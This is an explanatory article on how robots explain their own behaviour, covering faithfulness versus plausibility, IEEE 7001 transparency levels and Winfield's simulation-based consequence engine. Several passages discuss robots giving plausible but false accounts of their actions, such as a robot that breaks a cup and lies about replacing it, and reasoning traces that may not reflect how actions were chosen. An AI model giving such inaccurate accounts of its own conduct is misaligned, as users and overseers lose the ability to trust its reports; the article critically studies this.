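# What a robot that reasons about its own behaviour must disclose when it explains itself to a user

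## What does it mean for a robot to reason about its own behaviour?

A home-care robot carrying a glass of water across a living room turns aside and heads towards the wall. The woman waiting for the water can see nothing in its way and asks, "Why did you just do that?" Some robots can answer such a question themselves. A few have a simulation of their own body and surroundings, others keep a record of their goals, and some newer ones write out a line of reasoning in words before they move. Their answers may sound alike even when they are based on entirely different kinds of information.

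The scene is invented, but only slightly ahead of current practice. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a wheeled robot in a New Hampshire flat that leads a man with dementia through his exercises and prompts him to eat lunch or drink water. Helpful, lifelike home robots are "still mostly a pipe dream", according to the same story, but the people asking a robot to explain itself would be people like this couple, who are not engineers.

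### Controller, parameters and state

Every robot that acts on its own has a controller, which turns sensor readings into actions. Many times a second, the controller takes in data such as distances from a laser scanner and images from a camera, and outputs commands such as wheel speeds or the joint angles of an arm.

The controller's output depends on the robot's internal parameters and internal state as well as its sensor readings. Parameters are the numbers and settings that fix how the controller behaves, such as how close an obstacle may come before the robot turns, which of two tasks has priority, or the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts). State is the information the robot holds at a given moment, such as its active goal, its estimate of its own position or the current step of its plan. If the robot turns whenever something comes within 40 centimetres,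 that distance is a parameter and stays the same all day. The robot's estimate that something is 35 centimetres ahead is part of its state and may change a second later.

An engineer with the right logs could reconstruct the turn from these two sets of facts. The woman in the chair has no logs, so she relies on a self-explanation, which is the robot's own account of its behaviour. What that account can include depends on what the robot can consult when she asks.

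### Four kinds of robot

The simplest robots have almost no information to draw on when they explain themselves. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, a review by Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), describes reactive robots as machines that respond to each stimulus with one action at a time and have no model of the world. They also have no model of themselves. A robot vacuum cleaner that backs away when its bumper touches a chair leg works roughly like this, and so do many controllers trained by trial and error through model-free reinforcement learning. If somebody has built in a log, a reactive robot can report the sensor reading and the rule that the reading triggered, but this hardly counts as reasoning about its own behaviour. A separate program can always compose an explanation afterwards, but Sado and colleagues point out that such post-hoc explanations need not follow the process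 that led to the decision.

For a planner, reasoning about its own behaviour means tracing an action back to the recorded goals and beliefs that led to the plan. A planner holds explicit goals and a description of the world, which often includes the robot itself, and searches for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. In the most common version, the belief-desire-intention architecture, the robot stores its beliefs, its goals and the plan it has committed to. A log keeps all of this, and when a user asks a question, an algorithm selects the beliefs and goals that belong in the answer. Sado and colleagues illustrate this choice with a boy who opens a window. We could say he opened it because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. Both explanations are correct, but the first cites a belief and the second cites a goal.

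This works for steps that are in the plan. But many robots are hybrids, with a planner on top and a reactive layer underneath for quick responses. If the reactive layer caused the turn in the living room, the plan may still read "bring water to armchair" and contain nothing about the turn.

Some robots go further and try out their own actions before performing them. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, set out a design in which the robot carries an internal simulation, that is, a simulation of itself and of the surroundings that it currently perceives; he calls such a mechanism a consequence engine. A copy of the robot's real controller drives the simulated robot, so that the simulated robot reacts as the real one would. Winfield's example has a robot with a wall to its left and a deep hole straight ahead. It has four possible next actions, and the simulation runs each of them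 in turn:

- Moving ahead to the left ends in a collision with the wall.
- Moving straight ahead ends in the hole.
- Moving ahead to the right is safe and takes the robot 20 centimetres.
- Standing still is safe and takes it nowhere.

The simulation machinery passes the two safe actions to the controller, which picks the move to the right because it brings the robot closer to its destination. Here, reasoning about its own behaviour means predicting what its controller would do under several alternatives and what would result. The robot can therefore answer "why didn't you go straight on?" by citing a predicted fall. In principle, it could also answer a question about something that has not happened, such as "what would you do if I fell down?". But the simulation accounts for only part of the choice. It rules out the wall and the hole, and the controller then chooses moving over standing still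 through its ordinary way of selecting actions.

How much such a robot can explain also depends on what its simulation includes. Winfield mentions an earlier four-legged robot, by Bongard and colleagues, that used a simulation of its own body to recover from physical damage. Because that simulation didn't include the robot's surroundings, the robot might be able to explain why it was limping, but not why it went around a rug.

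The newest of the four designs is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. On its own, such a network gives a person very little to read, because no single weight in it corresponds to a reason. Some of these models, however, write text before they act, called a reasoning trace or embodied chain of thought. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes one such model. Given the instruction to pack a suitcase for a trip to London, a supervising model breaks the job into steps, one of which is to pack the rain jacket. The vision-language-action model divides that step into segments of a few seconds each, and can divide those into single motions such as "move the gripper to the left". It adds this text to its own input before it outputs a movement, so the text could influence what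 the arm does.

The team reports that the robots made more progress on tasks with many steps when the trace was switched on. It also claims that the trace makes the robot's behaviour more interpretable to users, based on what it calls qualitative evidence that people can inspect the trace and predict the robot's next steps from it. The practice extends beyond this laboratory, and *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey, calls chain-of-thought reasoning a well-known way to make models more interpretable. Google DeepMind has since released a newer model in the same family, which Parada announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). For a model of this kind, reasoning about its own behaviour means producing sentences about what it is about to do. Those sentences may have little to do with the movement, because a trace can improve a robot's performance without reflecting how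 the model selected the action, as Foutter, Cercola and colleagues argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026).

For the turn in the living room, the four designs might offer the woman something like this (the answers are invented):

| Kind of robot | What it can consult | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive robot | The last sensor reading and the rule it triggered, if a log exists | "Something was 35 centimetres in front of me." |
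| Planner with explicit goals | Logged goals, beliefs and plan steps | "I am fetching your tablets first, so that you can take them with the water." |
| Robot with an internal simulation | Predicted outcomes of the actions it simulated | "If I had gone straight on, I would have hit your walking frame." |
| Vision-language-action model with a reasoning trace | The text it wrote before moving | "The rug has a fold in it, so I will go round." |

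None of this implies that the robot is conscious. Winfield calls it "self-aware" only in the narrow sense that it has a model of itself and moderates its behaviour according to what the model predicts. He writes that the robot would have no sentience and would fail the mirror test, which some take as a test of self-awareness. A log of goals or a written trace gives no better grounds for calling a robot conscious.

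### Faithfulness and plausibility

The woman asked her question because the robot's behaviour didn't fit her mental model of it, which is her idea of how it works and what it will do next. She will use the answer to correct that model. Suppose she is told that the robot turned to avoid her walking frame. She moves the frame, but the next morning the robot turns in the same place, because the real cause was a patch of sunlight on the floor that its sensors mistook for an obstacle. The answer was plausible, meaning that it convinced her, but it wasn't faithful, because it didn't report what actually caused the turn. She now understands the robot less well than before she asked, and is more confident in her understanding.

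The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness became common in machine learning largely through Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems. They took both terms from earlier work. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They argue that researchers were conflating the two, often without saying which one they had measured. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), states that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

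A system could have one property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, describe a separate component that learns to write explanations from examples in text. The component gets better at producing what sounds like a good explanation, but nothing in its training ties it to the process it is supposed to explain.

They also explain why asking people to rate explanations won't show whether the explanations are faithful. Anyone who could judge that would already have to understand the model, and so wouldn't need the explanation. The ratings measure plausibility instead. This is awkward for robotics, where a questionnaire after the demonstration is the obvious test.

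Any explanation that a person can take in leaves something out, so for some inputs it will diverge from the real process. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use, on a given task or for a given range of inputs. Nobody has yet settled how to measure that degree. The late-2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* keeps their definition but still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

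### Sakai and Nagai's four requirements

A faithful explanation, such as a complete list of the robot's sensor readings, may still be useless to the person who hears it. In their survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) start from this problem and ask what a robot needs in order to explain itself to a particular person.

In one example, a man asks his robot for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. He may ask what it is doing (fetching a drink from the pantry), how that will get him a cold drink (it will pour the drink into a cup and add ice), and why it is going to the pantry at all. The robot might answer the last question by saying that the man's younger brother drank the cold one that morning.

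That answer works because it supplies the one fact that the man was missing. Sakai and Nagai, who build on earlier research on planning, turn this into a definition. In simplified notation, let Π be the man's picture of the situation, as the robot estimates it, let plan(Π) be what he would expect the robot to do given that picture, and let π be what the robot is in fact going to do. There is something to explain when

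plan(Π) ≠ π,

and an explanation is a piece of information ε such that

plan(Π + ε) = π.

If the man knew that his brother drank it, he too would send the robot to the pantry. Sakai and Nagai stress that ε is not the plan π itself, because reciting the whole plan would not tell him why. To find ε and communicate it, a robot must meet four requirements.

1. It needs a decision-making space that people can interpret. Its states and actions have to be things like "drink in pantry" and "add ice", and the robot should be able to acquire them for itself, because nobody can write out rules for every situation in advance.
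2. It has to estimate what the user knows and how the user plans. Most adults need no reminder that a locked front door takes a key; a toddler whose parents always open the door might.
3. It has to pick out the information that this user needs in order to make sense of its plan, and leave out the rest.
4. It has to put that information into a form that the user can take in, such as speech or a picture.

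In 2021, Sakai and Nagai sorted 25 existing methods by the requirements each addressed, and none addressed more than two. They found no method that estimated a person's internal model well. A robot that writes fluent sentences about its next movement now meets much of the fourth requirement, but fluency does little to meet the second and third, which depend on the listener.

The definition also doesn't require ε to be true, which matters a good deal for the woman and her glass of water. Under the first requirement, Sakai and Nagai allow the interpretable version of the robot's decision-making to approximate the internal one, and none of the four requirements specifies how close the approximation must be. They take up untrue explanations separately, as an ethical question for future research. A robot that solves a hard mathematical problem with a complicated formula and then explains the solution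 with a simple figure seems to them to do no particular harm. They are less comfortable with a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains the replacement by saying that the old cup was dirty or that today is the owner's birthday.

Both robots give an account that differs from what happened inside them, and either account might satisfy the listener. The first kind of simplification is probably unavoidable if the woman in the living room is to get an answer she can use. Which facts about the robot is she owed, and how could she or anyone else check them?

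## What counts as a transparent robot?

What a robot must disclose to a user depends on what "transparent" means, and people use the word in quite different ways. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, in which transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73. But they complain that each set has its own vague definition of transparency, and that researchers disagree about it just as much.

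### Rival definitions

Suppose the home-care robot is a white plastic column on wheels that nobody could mistake for a person. Its manufacturer has published the controller's parameters, including the 40-centimetre distance at which it turns away from an obstacle. The robot keeps a log of its sensor readings, but it can't answer questions. One morning the patch of sunlight on the floor makes it turn aside while it is carrying the glass of water. Is this robot transparent?

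The white column easily qualifies as transparent under the UK's Principles of Robotics, which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK research funder, published in 2011. Under principle four, designers should not deceive vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The column would qualify even if it turned at random, because the principle concerns what a robot is, not why it acts.

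Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, object that a manufacturer could satisfy this wording with technical documentation on a website. The user would then have to find, read and understand it, which may be too much for elderly people and others without technical training.

The robot also counts as transparent if transparency means disclosure. Winfield and colleagues cite Spagnolli and colleagues, who define transparency as the extent to which a system discloses the processes or parameters that relate to its functioning. The woman could look up the 40 centimetres, but she still wouldn't know why the robot turned this morning, when she could see nothing in its way. If a neural network controlled the robot and the manufacturer published every weight, she would know even less.

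Chatila and colleagues, whom Winfield and colleagues also cite, give a definition closer to her question. They call a system transparent if it is possible to discover how and why it made a decision. Whether this robot qualifies depends on who is investigating. An engineer could find a reading of 35 centimetres in the log, visit the flat at the same hour and notice the sunlight, but the woman could not.

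Theodorou and colleagues define a transparent robot as one whose user can request "accurate interpretations" of its capabilities, goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability, and of any unexpected events, in a form that people can understand. This robot does not meet that definition because it cannot take such requests.

Suppose we fix that by giving the robot a voice, and it says, "I went round your walking frame." Theodorou and colleagues had earlier asked for accurate interpretations, but in a 2017 version of their definition, quoted by Winfield and colleagues, they ask for "meaningful explanations" instead. The robot's sentence is meaningful but inaccurate, so the robot would fail the earlier wording but might satisfy the later one, taken by itself.

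Researchers who study how people interact with robots often define transparency by its effect on the person. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix et al., 2024) collects several such definitions. In one, transparency is the opposite of unpredictability. In another, it is how well users understand the robot's abilities, intentions and constraints. By these definitions, the same robot could be transparent to an engineer but not to someone without technical training.

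Newer work has not settled what counts as transparent. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (2025) lists four criteria: people can inspect the algorithms, they receive clear explanations of the system's functions and limits, they can analyse its decisions while it operates, and they learn which ethical principles went into its design. The white column lets people inspect its algorithms to some extent but doesn't tell them which ethical principles went into its design. Most other definitions don't require disclosure of those principles.

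### The definition in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), is meant to make transparency something an assessor can check. Winfield, who designed the consequence engine, chaired the group that wrote it. He set out the thinking behind it in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), arguing that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He called this proposition radical. IEEE approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022.

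The draft described by Winfield and colleagues defines transparency as a transfer of information to a stakeholder from an autonomous system "or its designers", so a manual can count as well as a spoken answer. The information has to meet three conditions.

The information must be honest. Winfield and colleagues explain that false or deceptive information does not comply. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes an August 2021 draft that has "truthful" where the earlier draft has "honest". It reports no significant changes relevant to its study between the August 2021 draft and the published standard. "Truthful" is probably the better word for a machine, because we still call a person honest if they sincerely say something false, and a robot's explanation can be false even if nobody meant to mislead.

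What the robot says must also be relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour. If the woman asks about the turn, this excludes unrelated truths such as the robot's battery level. But being relevant to the causes is a weaker requirement than stating the cause. For example, "bright light can confuse my sensors" is relevant to the turn, even though it doesn't state that bright light confused them this morning.

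Finally, the robot must give the information in a form and at a level of abstraction that are meaningful to the person receiving it. An accident investigator may want the reading of 35 centimetres and the time to the millisecond, while the woman may want to hear that the robot detected something on the floor, which could have been the sunlight. Theodorou and colleagues give a similar example, in which a display could show a progress bar instead of listing each action the robot is taking towards a goal.

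Winfield and colleagues made explainability a part of transparency because the standard has to serve both experts and laypeople. The draft defines explainability as the extent to which non-experts can access the system's internal state and decision-making processes. The white column's log makes it transparent to an investigator but doesn't make it explainable to the woman. A robot can't be explainable without being transparent, since a dishonest explanation doesn't count as transparency.

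Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) use the terms differently in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*. For them, "transparency" mostly covers what a robot does and how, while "explainability" covers accounts that also give the reason. Their robot model announces its next movement in words, which they call transparent behaviour even though the person has to infer why the robot is moving. Under IEEE 7001, such an announcement would have to include something relevant to the causes of the movement. The IEEE definition has the advantage that its honesty condition also covers explanations for laypeople, who are the least able to notice a false one.

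### Levels for users and for accident investigators

A definition doesn't tell a manufacturer what to build, so the standard adds levels. It distinguishes five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. Winfield and colleagues print two of the scales in shortened form, as they apply to robots:

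| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's previous action in displayed or spoken text | A log that follows an open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions |
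| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

The simulation at level 2 for users is an on-screen training aid, not the internal simulation that some robots run before they act. The August 2021 draft that Schor and colleagues used fills the gap at level 5 with a continuous explanation of the robot's behaviour that adapts to the user's needs and context.

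At level 1, the woman can read that the robot turns when it detects an obstacle. At level 3, she can ask about a particular turn. At level 4, she can ask things like "what would you do if I fell down?" or "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?", and use the answers to build a mental model of the robot before anything goes wrong.

The levels for users are not cumulative, so a robot can meet level 3 without meeting levels 1 and 2. A designer may provide the interactive version instead of the manual, and a robot could have a "why" function with neither. An assessment therefore has to list every level that the robot meets. The levels for accident investigators do build on one another. A log that records reasons must also record everything the lower levels require, including decisions and sensor readings. An investigator needs the sensor data to check the stated reason for a decision.

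The drafters deliberately set some levels beyond what robots could do at the time. Level 1 describes what a well-designed robot would already have. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues judged that levels 3 and 4 for users went beyond the state of the art, although methods such as internal simulation were emerging. Level 4 for investigators is also hard to meet, because the logger needs access to processes inside the control system that the robot's software interface doesn't normally expose.

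However, a robot needs to reach only level 1 for a single group to comply, so an ordinary manual would be enough. Winfield and colleagues say that stating only that a system complies would be misleading, and ask for a description that covers every group. Each group's level is also independent of the others, so a robot that explains its actions to the user but keeps no record of them may reach level 3 for users and level 0 for investigators.

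### A toy bear and a hospital vacuum cleaner

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the standard with two fictional products, one that already exists in their scenario and one that a company is about to design. The first is RoboTED, an internet-connected teddy bear that talks to a child through a chatbot. It has cameras for eyes, recognises faces, and can shuffle and crawl on motorised limbs.

Before its transparency assessment, the bear goes through an ethical risk assessment under the British standard BS 8611. Robohub's *RoboTed a case study in ethical risk assessment* explains that the standard defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. The risk assessment finds that the child may become addicted to the bear or believe that it cares for them, and that the child and parents may trust it too much. It also finds that the bear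 has weak security and no event log, and that hardly anyone could investigate an accident without a log. The transparency assessment assumes that the manufacturer has since added a recorder.

RoboTED gets levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual for parents and an interactive online guide for parents and children. It gets level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot when someone switches it on or wakes it up. This requirement is roughly the EPSRC's principle four, used here as the first level on one of five scales. The bear also reaches level 2 for certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers.

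The bear doesn't get level 3 for users, so the child has no recognised way of asking it why it did something. But the bear contains a chatbot, and a child who asks why it crawled under the table may well get an answer. Winfield and colleagues don't discuss this, which may have seemed a minor point in 2021. If the chatbot has no access to the program that moves the legs, it can still answer a "why" question, but its answer is a guess. An assessor who only checked whether the bear responds could give it a level it doesn't meet.

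The second product is a cleaning robot for hospitals, clinics and elder-care homes. An invented company, nextVac, already sells vacuum cleaners for private homes and wants to enter this market. It visits healthcare sites, talks to staff and cleaning contractors, and writes down the levels that its new robot must reach before any engineer designs it:

- For users, it must reach levels 1 and 2, through a full manual and an interactive guide.
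- For the public, it must reach levels 1 and 2. Lights and sounds show what the robot is doing, visible cues show where its sensors are, and public information explains which data it stores.
- For certifiers, it must reach level 3, which includes a simulation of the robot that they can examine.
- For accident investigators, it must reach level 3, with a log of high-level decisions that contains no personal data.
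- For lawyers, it must reach level 4, with records of quality management, risk assessment and ethical governance.

The company doesn't require the robot to meet levels 3 and 4 for users because it doesn't expect the robot to need a complex interface. The robot will have only a few behaviours, and warning lights and sounds will indicate each of them. For accident investigators, the company stops at level 3 because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn.

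Winfield and colleagues value this step because it makes a company justify the levels it leaves out. The justification for users is only partly convincing, though. A light can show that the robot is turning, but not why. If each behaviour has a single obvious cause, nobody needs to ask. But in an elder-care home, a robot that stops outside the same bedroom every night would puzzle people however few behaviours it has, and the decision log would help an investigator but not the person in the bedroom.

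### The standard since 2022

The standard has changed little since its publication. IEEE (2022) lists it as active and shows no superseded version and no current project in the working group that wrote it. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, also lists the December 2021 edition, IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), as active and most current.

The scope text of IEEE 7001, reproduced in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, describes it as an umbrella standard from which versions for particular domains might develop. Winfield and colleagues imagined a 7001.1 and a 7001.2, for instance on vehicles and healthcare, and counted such versions as one sign of the standard's success. None seems to have appeared by late 2026. IEEE 7014, a related standard on machines that imitate empathy, already has an offshoot, which IEEE's *PARs Under Development* lists as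 7014.1-2026.

Newer standards address related topics but do not replace this one. IEEE (2025) published a standard on identifying whether an agent is a human or a machine, which addresses the concern of principle four. ISO/IEC (2025) published a taxonomy of the information that different people may need about an AI system.

Nobody appears to have published an assessment of a real robot against the levels of IEEE 7001. The nearest case is perhaps *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues, including Winfield, which used the risk assessment method of BS 8611 and a planning tool called the ethics canvas. *A case study in designing trustworthy interactions*, by Zhong, Fraile and colleagues, applied general ethical guidelines on transparency to the design of a socially assistive robot. Both studies show that people can do this kind of work on real machines,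 but not whether two assessors would give the same robot the same IEEE levels.

Some designers had doubts about the levels from the start. Schor and colleagues surveyed and interviewed designers of algorithmic systems between September and December 2021. The participants thought transparency was important and hard to build, and they welcomed support, but many did not find the standard's recommendations particularly appropriate. This may help explain the lack of published assessments, but the evidence is weak because the study came before the standard's final publication and covered algorithmic systems in general, not robots.

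### Would the standard catch a false explanation?

Winfield and colleagues report that the drafting group discussed whether a log is enough or whether people need an explanation that puts the information in context. To provide that context, the system has to interpret what happened, and its interpretation could introduce biases or errors.

The sunlight on the floor is an example of this. The log correctly records a mistaken sensor reading of something 35 centimetres ahead. When the robot turned the log into the sentence "I went round your walking frame", it introduced an error by identifying the object, which the sensor had not done. But the woman can't use the log, so if the robot withheld the sentence, she would have no explanation she could use.

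The drafters did not settle whether a neural network is transparent if an expert can inspect every part of it and still not understand the behaviour that emerges. They wrote that such networks challenge explainability at least, if not necessarily transparency in general. They also worried that explanations might make people over-confident in a system or reveal private information, for example about the child who owns RoboTED.

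Does "honest" then amount to a requirement of faithfulness? It does in part. Consider three answers that the robot might give when the woman asks about the turn:

1. "I went round your walking frame."
2. "I turn when I detect something within 40 centimetres."
3. "I detected something 35 centimetres ahead, but I may have been wrong, because bright light can confuse my sensors."

The first explanation is false, so it fails the standard's definition, whether or not anyone intended to deceive the woman. The second and third are both true, relevant to the causes and easy to understand, so both seem to pass. But the third is much more faithful to what happened. After hearing the second, she may search the floor for an object that isn't there.

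The second answer is arguably deceptive if the manufacturer knows about the problem with sunlight and words the answer to hide it. That is harder to argue if nobody thought about sunlight. The definition therefore requires only that what an explanation asserts about the causes is true, and the explanation may leave out some things that mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and the definition does not specify a degree.

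The method of assessment is a bigger weakness than the definition. Winfield and colleagues describe the test for every level as whether the required property is "demonstrably present". For level 3, an assessor might put a walking frame in the robot's path on a sunny floor, watch the robot turn, and then press the button. The robot says that it went round the walking frame. The function is present and the answer fits the scene, so the assessor has no reason to suspect that the robot would have turned without the frame there.

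To check the robot's answer, the assessor would have to remove the frame and see whether the robot still turns, or compare the answer with an independent record. The levels published by Winfield and colleagues require neither. Because the scales are independent, the robot may not even have a log. A log that records reasons, as level 4 for investigators requires, would help only if those reasons came from the process that selected the action. If the program that composes the robot's spoken answers also wrote the reasons in the log, the answers and the log would agree but could both be wrong.

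Under the standard's definition, a false answer isn't an explanation, so a strict assessor would refuse to count it. But the assessor would first have to discover that the answer is false, and checking that a function exists will rarely reveal that.

Asking users would not show whether a robot's explanations are true. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a questionnaire called TOROS with 1,223 participants. It has 26 statements, grouped under illegibility, explainability and predictability, and people rate their agreement on a seven-point scale. In one experiment, participants saw pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station and judged how understandable and predictable it was. As its developers say, TOROS measures perceived transparency, which is useful for finding out whether people understand an explanation at all. But a false explanation could still score well if it was convincing,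 for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave.

A definition from Danish Standards comes closer to what an assessor would need. It describes transparency as an explanation of how a system arrived at a conclusion, which people can achieve by reviewing the inference trace and the origin of the data. The inference trace is the record of the steps that led to the conclusion, so this definition ties the explanation to the process. A planner's log can supply such a record fairly directly. A reasoning trace may look like one, but it may have played no part in selecting the movement. The outcomes that a consequence engine predicts help determine the action, so an assessor could compare a record of them with the robot's answer.

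## How can a robot explain itself by simulating its own actions?

To use simulation to answer "why did you just do that?", the home-care robot needs to predict what its possible actions would have led to and put those predictions into words. Engineers have built robots that make such predictions and act on them, but robots that also explain them to a user are still mostly theoretical.

### The consequence engine, step by step

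The predictions come from Winfield's consequence engine. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, describe a working version in detail. About twice a second, it goes through these steps:

1. An object tracker supplies the positions and directions of the robot and of everything that moves nearby. The simulation starts from this snapshot.
2. The engine takes a list of candidate actions, such as driving to one of several points on the floor.
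3. For each candidate, the simulator runs the scene forward by about ten seconds. A copy of the robot's own controller, running exactly the same code, drives the simulated robot, and other models drive whatever else is moving. The result is a set of predicted paths.
4. An evaluator checks the paths for danger. In this version, an action is dangerous if another robot would come closer than 22 centimetres at any moment.
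5. A module called the safety logic weighs that verdict against how well the action serves the robot's task, and gives the action a score.
6. The robot's real controller receives the scores and normally carries out the action with the highest one.

The engine then discards its results and starts again from a new snapshot.

The scoring in step 5 is simple. The designer gives each action x a base value b(x), which is higher the more the action helps with the task. Then

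score(x) = b(x) if the evaluator finds no danger,

score(x) = b(x) − P if it finds danger.

P is a penalty, typically 100 times the largest base value, so a dangerous action ranks below any safe one, however much it would help with the task.

All this happens alongside the robot's main control loop. With the engine switched off, the robot would still drive around and avoid obstacles, but it could no longer test an action before carrying it out. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield calls the engine a "governor" and stresses that it only rules out actions. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018), he allows it a slightly larger role, in which it may also recommend new actions, for instance to prevent an accident.

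As in Winfield's example of the wall and the hole, the engine's output explains only why the robot ruled out an action. The choice among the safe actions depends on base values set by the designer. The controller is also partly independent of the engine. Blum and colleagues point out that it could in principle pick an action with a lower score, and their robots had an infrared reflex for avoiding obstacles that ran ten times a second, regardless of what the engine was doing.

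The designer also decides what counts as danger. Winfield's 2014 post mentions actions that are unsafe, that break an ethical rule, or that a standard for personal care robots doesn't allow. The engine can give only the kinds of reason that its evaluator checks. If the home-care robot's evaluator measures only distance, the robot can't truthfully say that it took the long way round to avoid waking somebody.

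A "safe" result also applies only to the period simulated. On the laptop that Blum and colleagues used, the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing produced 300 seconds of simulated movement, or 30 actions of ten seconds each. To reduce computation, the engine simulated only an area of attention around the robot. It also varied the simulated period between 7.5 and 15 seconds. After a safe result, it lengthened the period by 50% for the next test of that action. After a dangerous result, it shortened the period by 20% and immediately ran the simulation again.

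More computing power would not make a much longer look-ahead useful. Prediction errors grow with time, and in a long enough simulation almost every action ends with somebody too close. The engine would then reject every action, leaving the robot unable to act. So when such a robot reports that an action was safe, it means safe by the evaluator's definition, near the robot, for the next several seconds.

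### The corridor experiment

Blum and colleagues tested the engine in a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide. They used six e-pucks, small wheeled robots with a top speed of about 10 centimetres a second. One robot had the engine and had to get from one end of the corridor to the other. The other five moved at random and could only avoid obstacles. They stood in for people looking at their phones as they walk.

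For comparison, the first robot also made the journey without the engine. It headed straight for the far end and relied on its infrared sensors, which react at a range of a few centimetres. Both runs in each pair began from the same starting positions. The team ran 54 pairs with real robots and 88 with the whole experiment in simulation.

The main measure was the danger ratio, the percentage of the run during which another robot was inside the 22-centimetre safety distance. It doesn't count collisions, which the infrared reflex prevented even without the engine. The averages were as follows:

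| Measure | Real robots, no engine | Real robots, with engine | Simulated robots, no engine | Simulated robots, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger ratio | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Time to reach the end | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Distance covered | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Simulations per time step | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

In Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), Winfield says that the danger ratio fell from about 20% to zero, with the engine running 8 to 10 simulations per time step. That is a fair description of the simulated runs, but with real robots the ratio fell by more than 90% without reaching zero. The simulated robots had an advantage because they moved in the same simulator that the engine used to predict their movements, so differences between simulation and reality couldn't affect the predictions.

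Blum and colleagues report that the added safety required about 50% more time and 30% more distance. For the real robots, the averages in the table show increases of 61% and 37%. Time rose more than distance because the robot sometimes stood still and let the others pass.

These are good results for a proof of concept, which is all that Blum and colleagues claim. But the conditions were much easier than those in a living room. An overhead motion-capture system tracked reflective markers on every robot, and the simulator ran on a laptop that communicated with the robot over a wireless network. The engine also had the other robots' controllers, so it could predict their reactions to walls and to each other. A robot in a living room would have no markers to track the woman in the armchair and no controller to predict her reactions.

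The experiment showed that a robot can choose its actions by simulating their consequences, and can do so quickly enough to be useful. This matters for explanation because the robot made its predictions before it moved and used them in choosing what to do. However, the robot had no way to answer questions, and nobody in the corridor asked it any.

### Winfield's proposal to re-run and narrate

Winfield noticed that every action the engine tests is a very short story. The story is fiction if the robot doesn't carry out the action, as in "if I had turned left I would have collided with a wall", and history if it does, as in "I turned right and reached my goal". The engine normally discards both kinds, but Winfield proposed that the robot should be able to speak them using ordinary speech synthesis.

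He first imagined one robot telling such a story to another. The listening robot would recognise the words, turn them back into an action and run it in its own simulator. Because both robots have the same machinery, the listener could work out what would happen in the story without moving.

Winfield then applied the idea to an elderly person and her care robot. The robot's designers probably gave it some model of her. She has no model of the robot, or perhaps a completely wrong one based on preconceptions about how robots behave. When it does something that makes no sense to her, she trusts it less and it becomes less useful. He wanted her to be able to ask two kinds of question, which later became levels 3 and 4 for users in IEEE 7001.

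When a user asks "why did you just do that?", the robot would look up its most recent sequence of actions in a memory of what has happened to it and what it has done. It would then rerun that sequence in its simulator and narrate the result. Winfield gives the example answer "I turned left because I didn't want to bump into you".

When the user asks "what would you do if I fell down?", the robot would have to interpret the question and set its simulator to the situation she describes, instead of the one its sensors detect. It would then run the simulation and describe the action it predicts it would take. This combines the two roles in the storytelling idea, because the robot listens to the user's story and then tells her how it ends.

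Winfield calls this a thought experiment. The robots in his paper crossed corridors, rescued other robots and imitated each other's goals, but none of them answered a question from a person.

The proposal is attractive because the explanation would come from the same machinery that helped choose the action. In *How to Make a Robot Use Theory of Mind*, a 2018 Scientific American report on Winfield's work, the roboticist Henny Admoni, who was not involved, says the benefit of his approach is that the system can explain why it did something.

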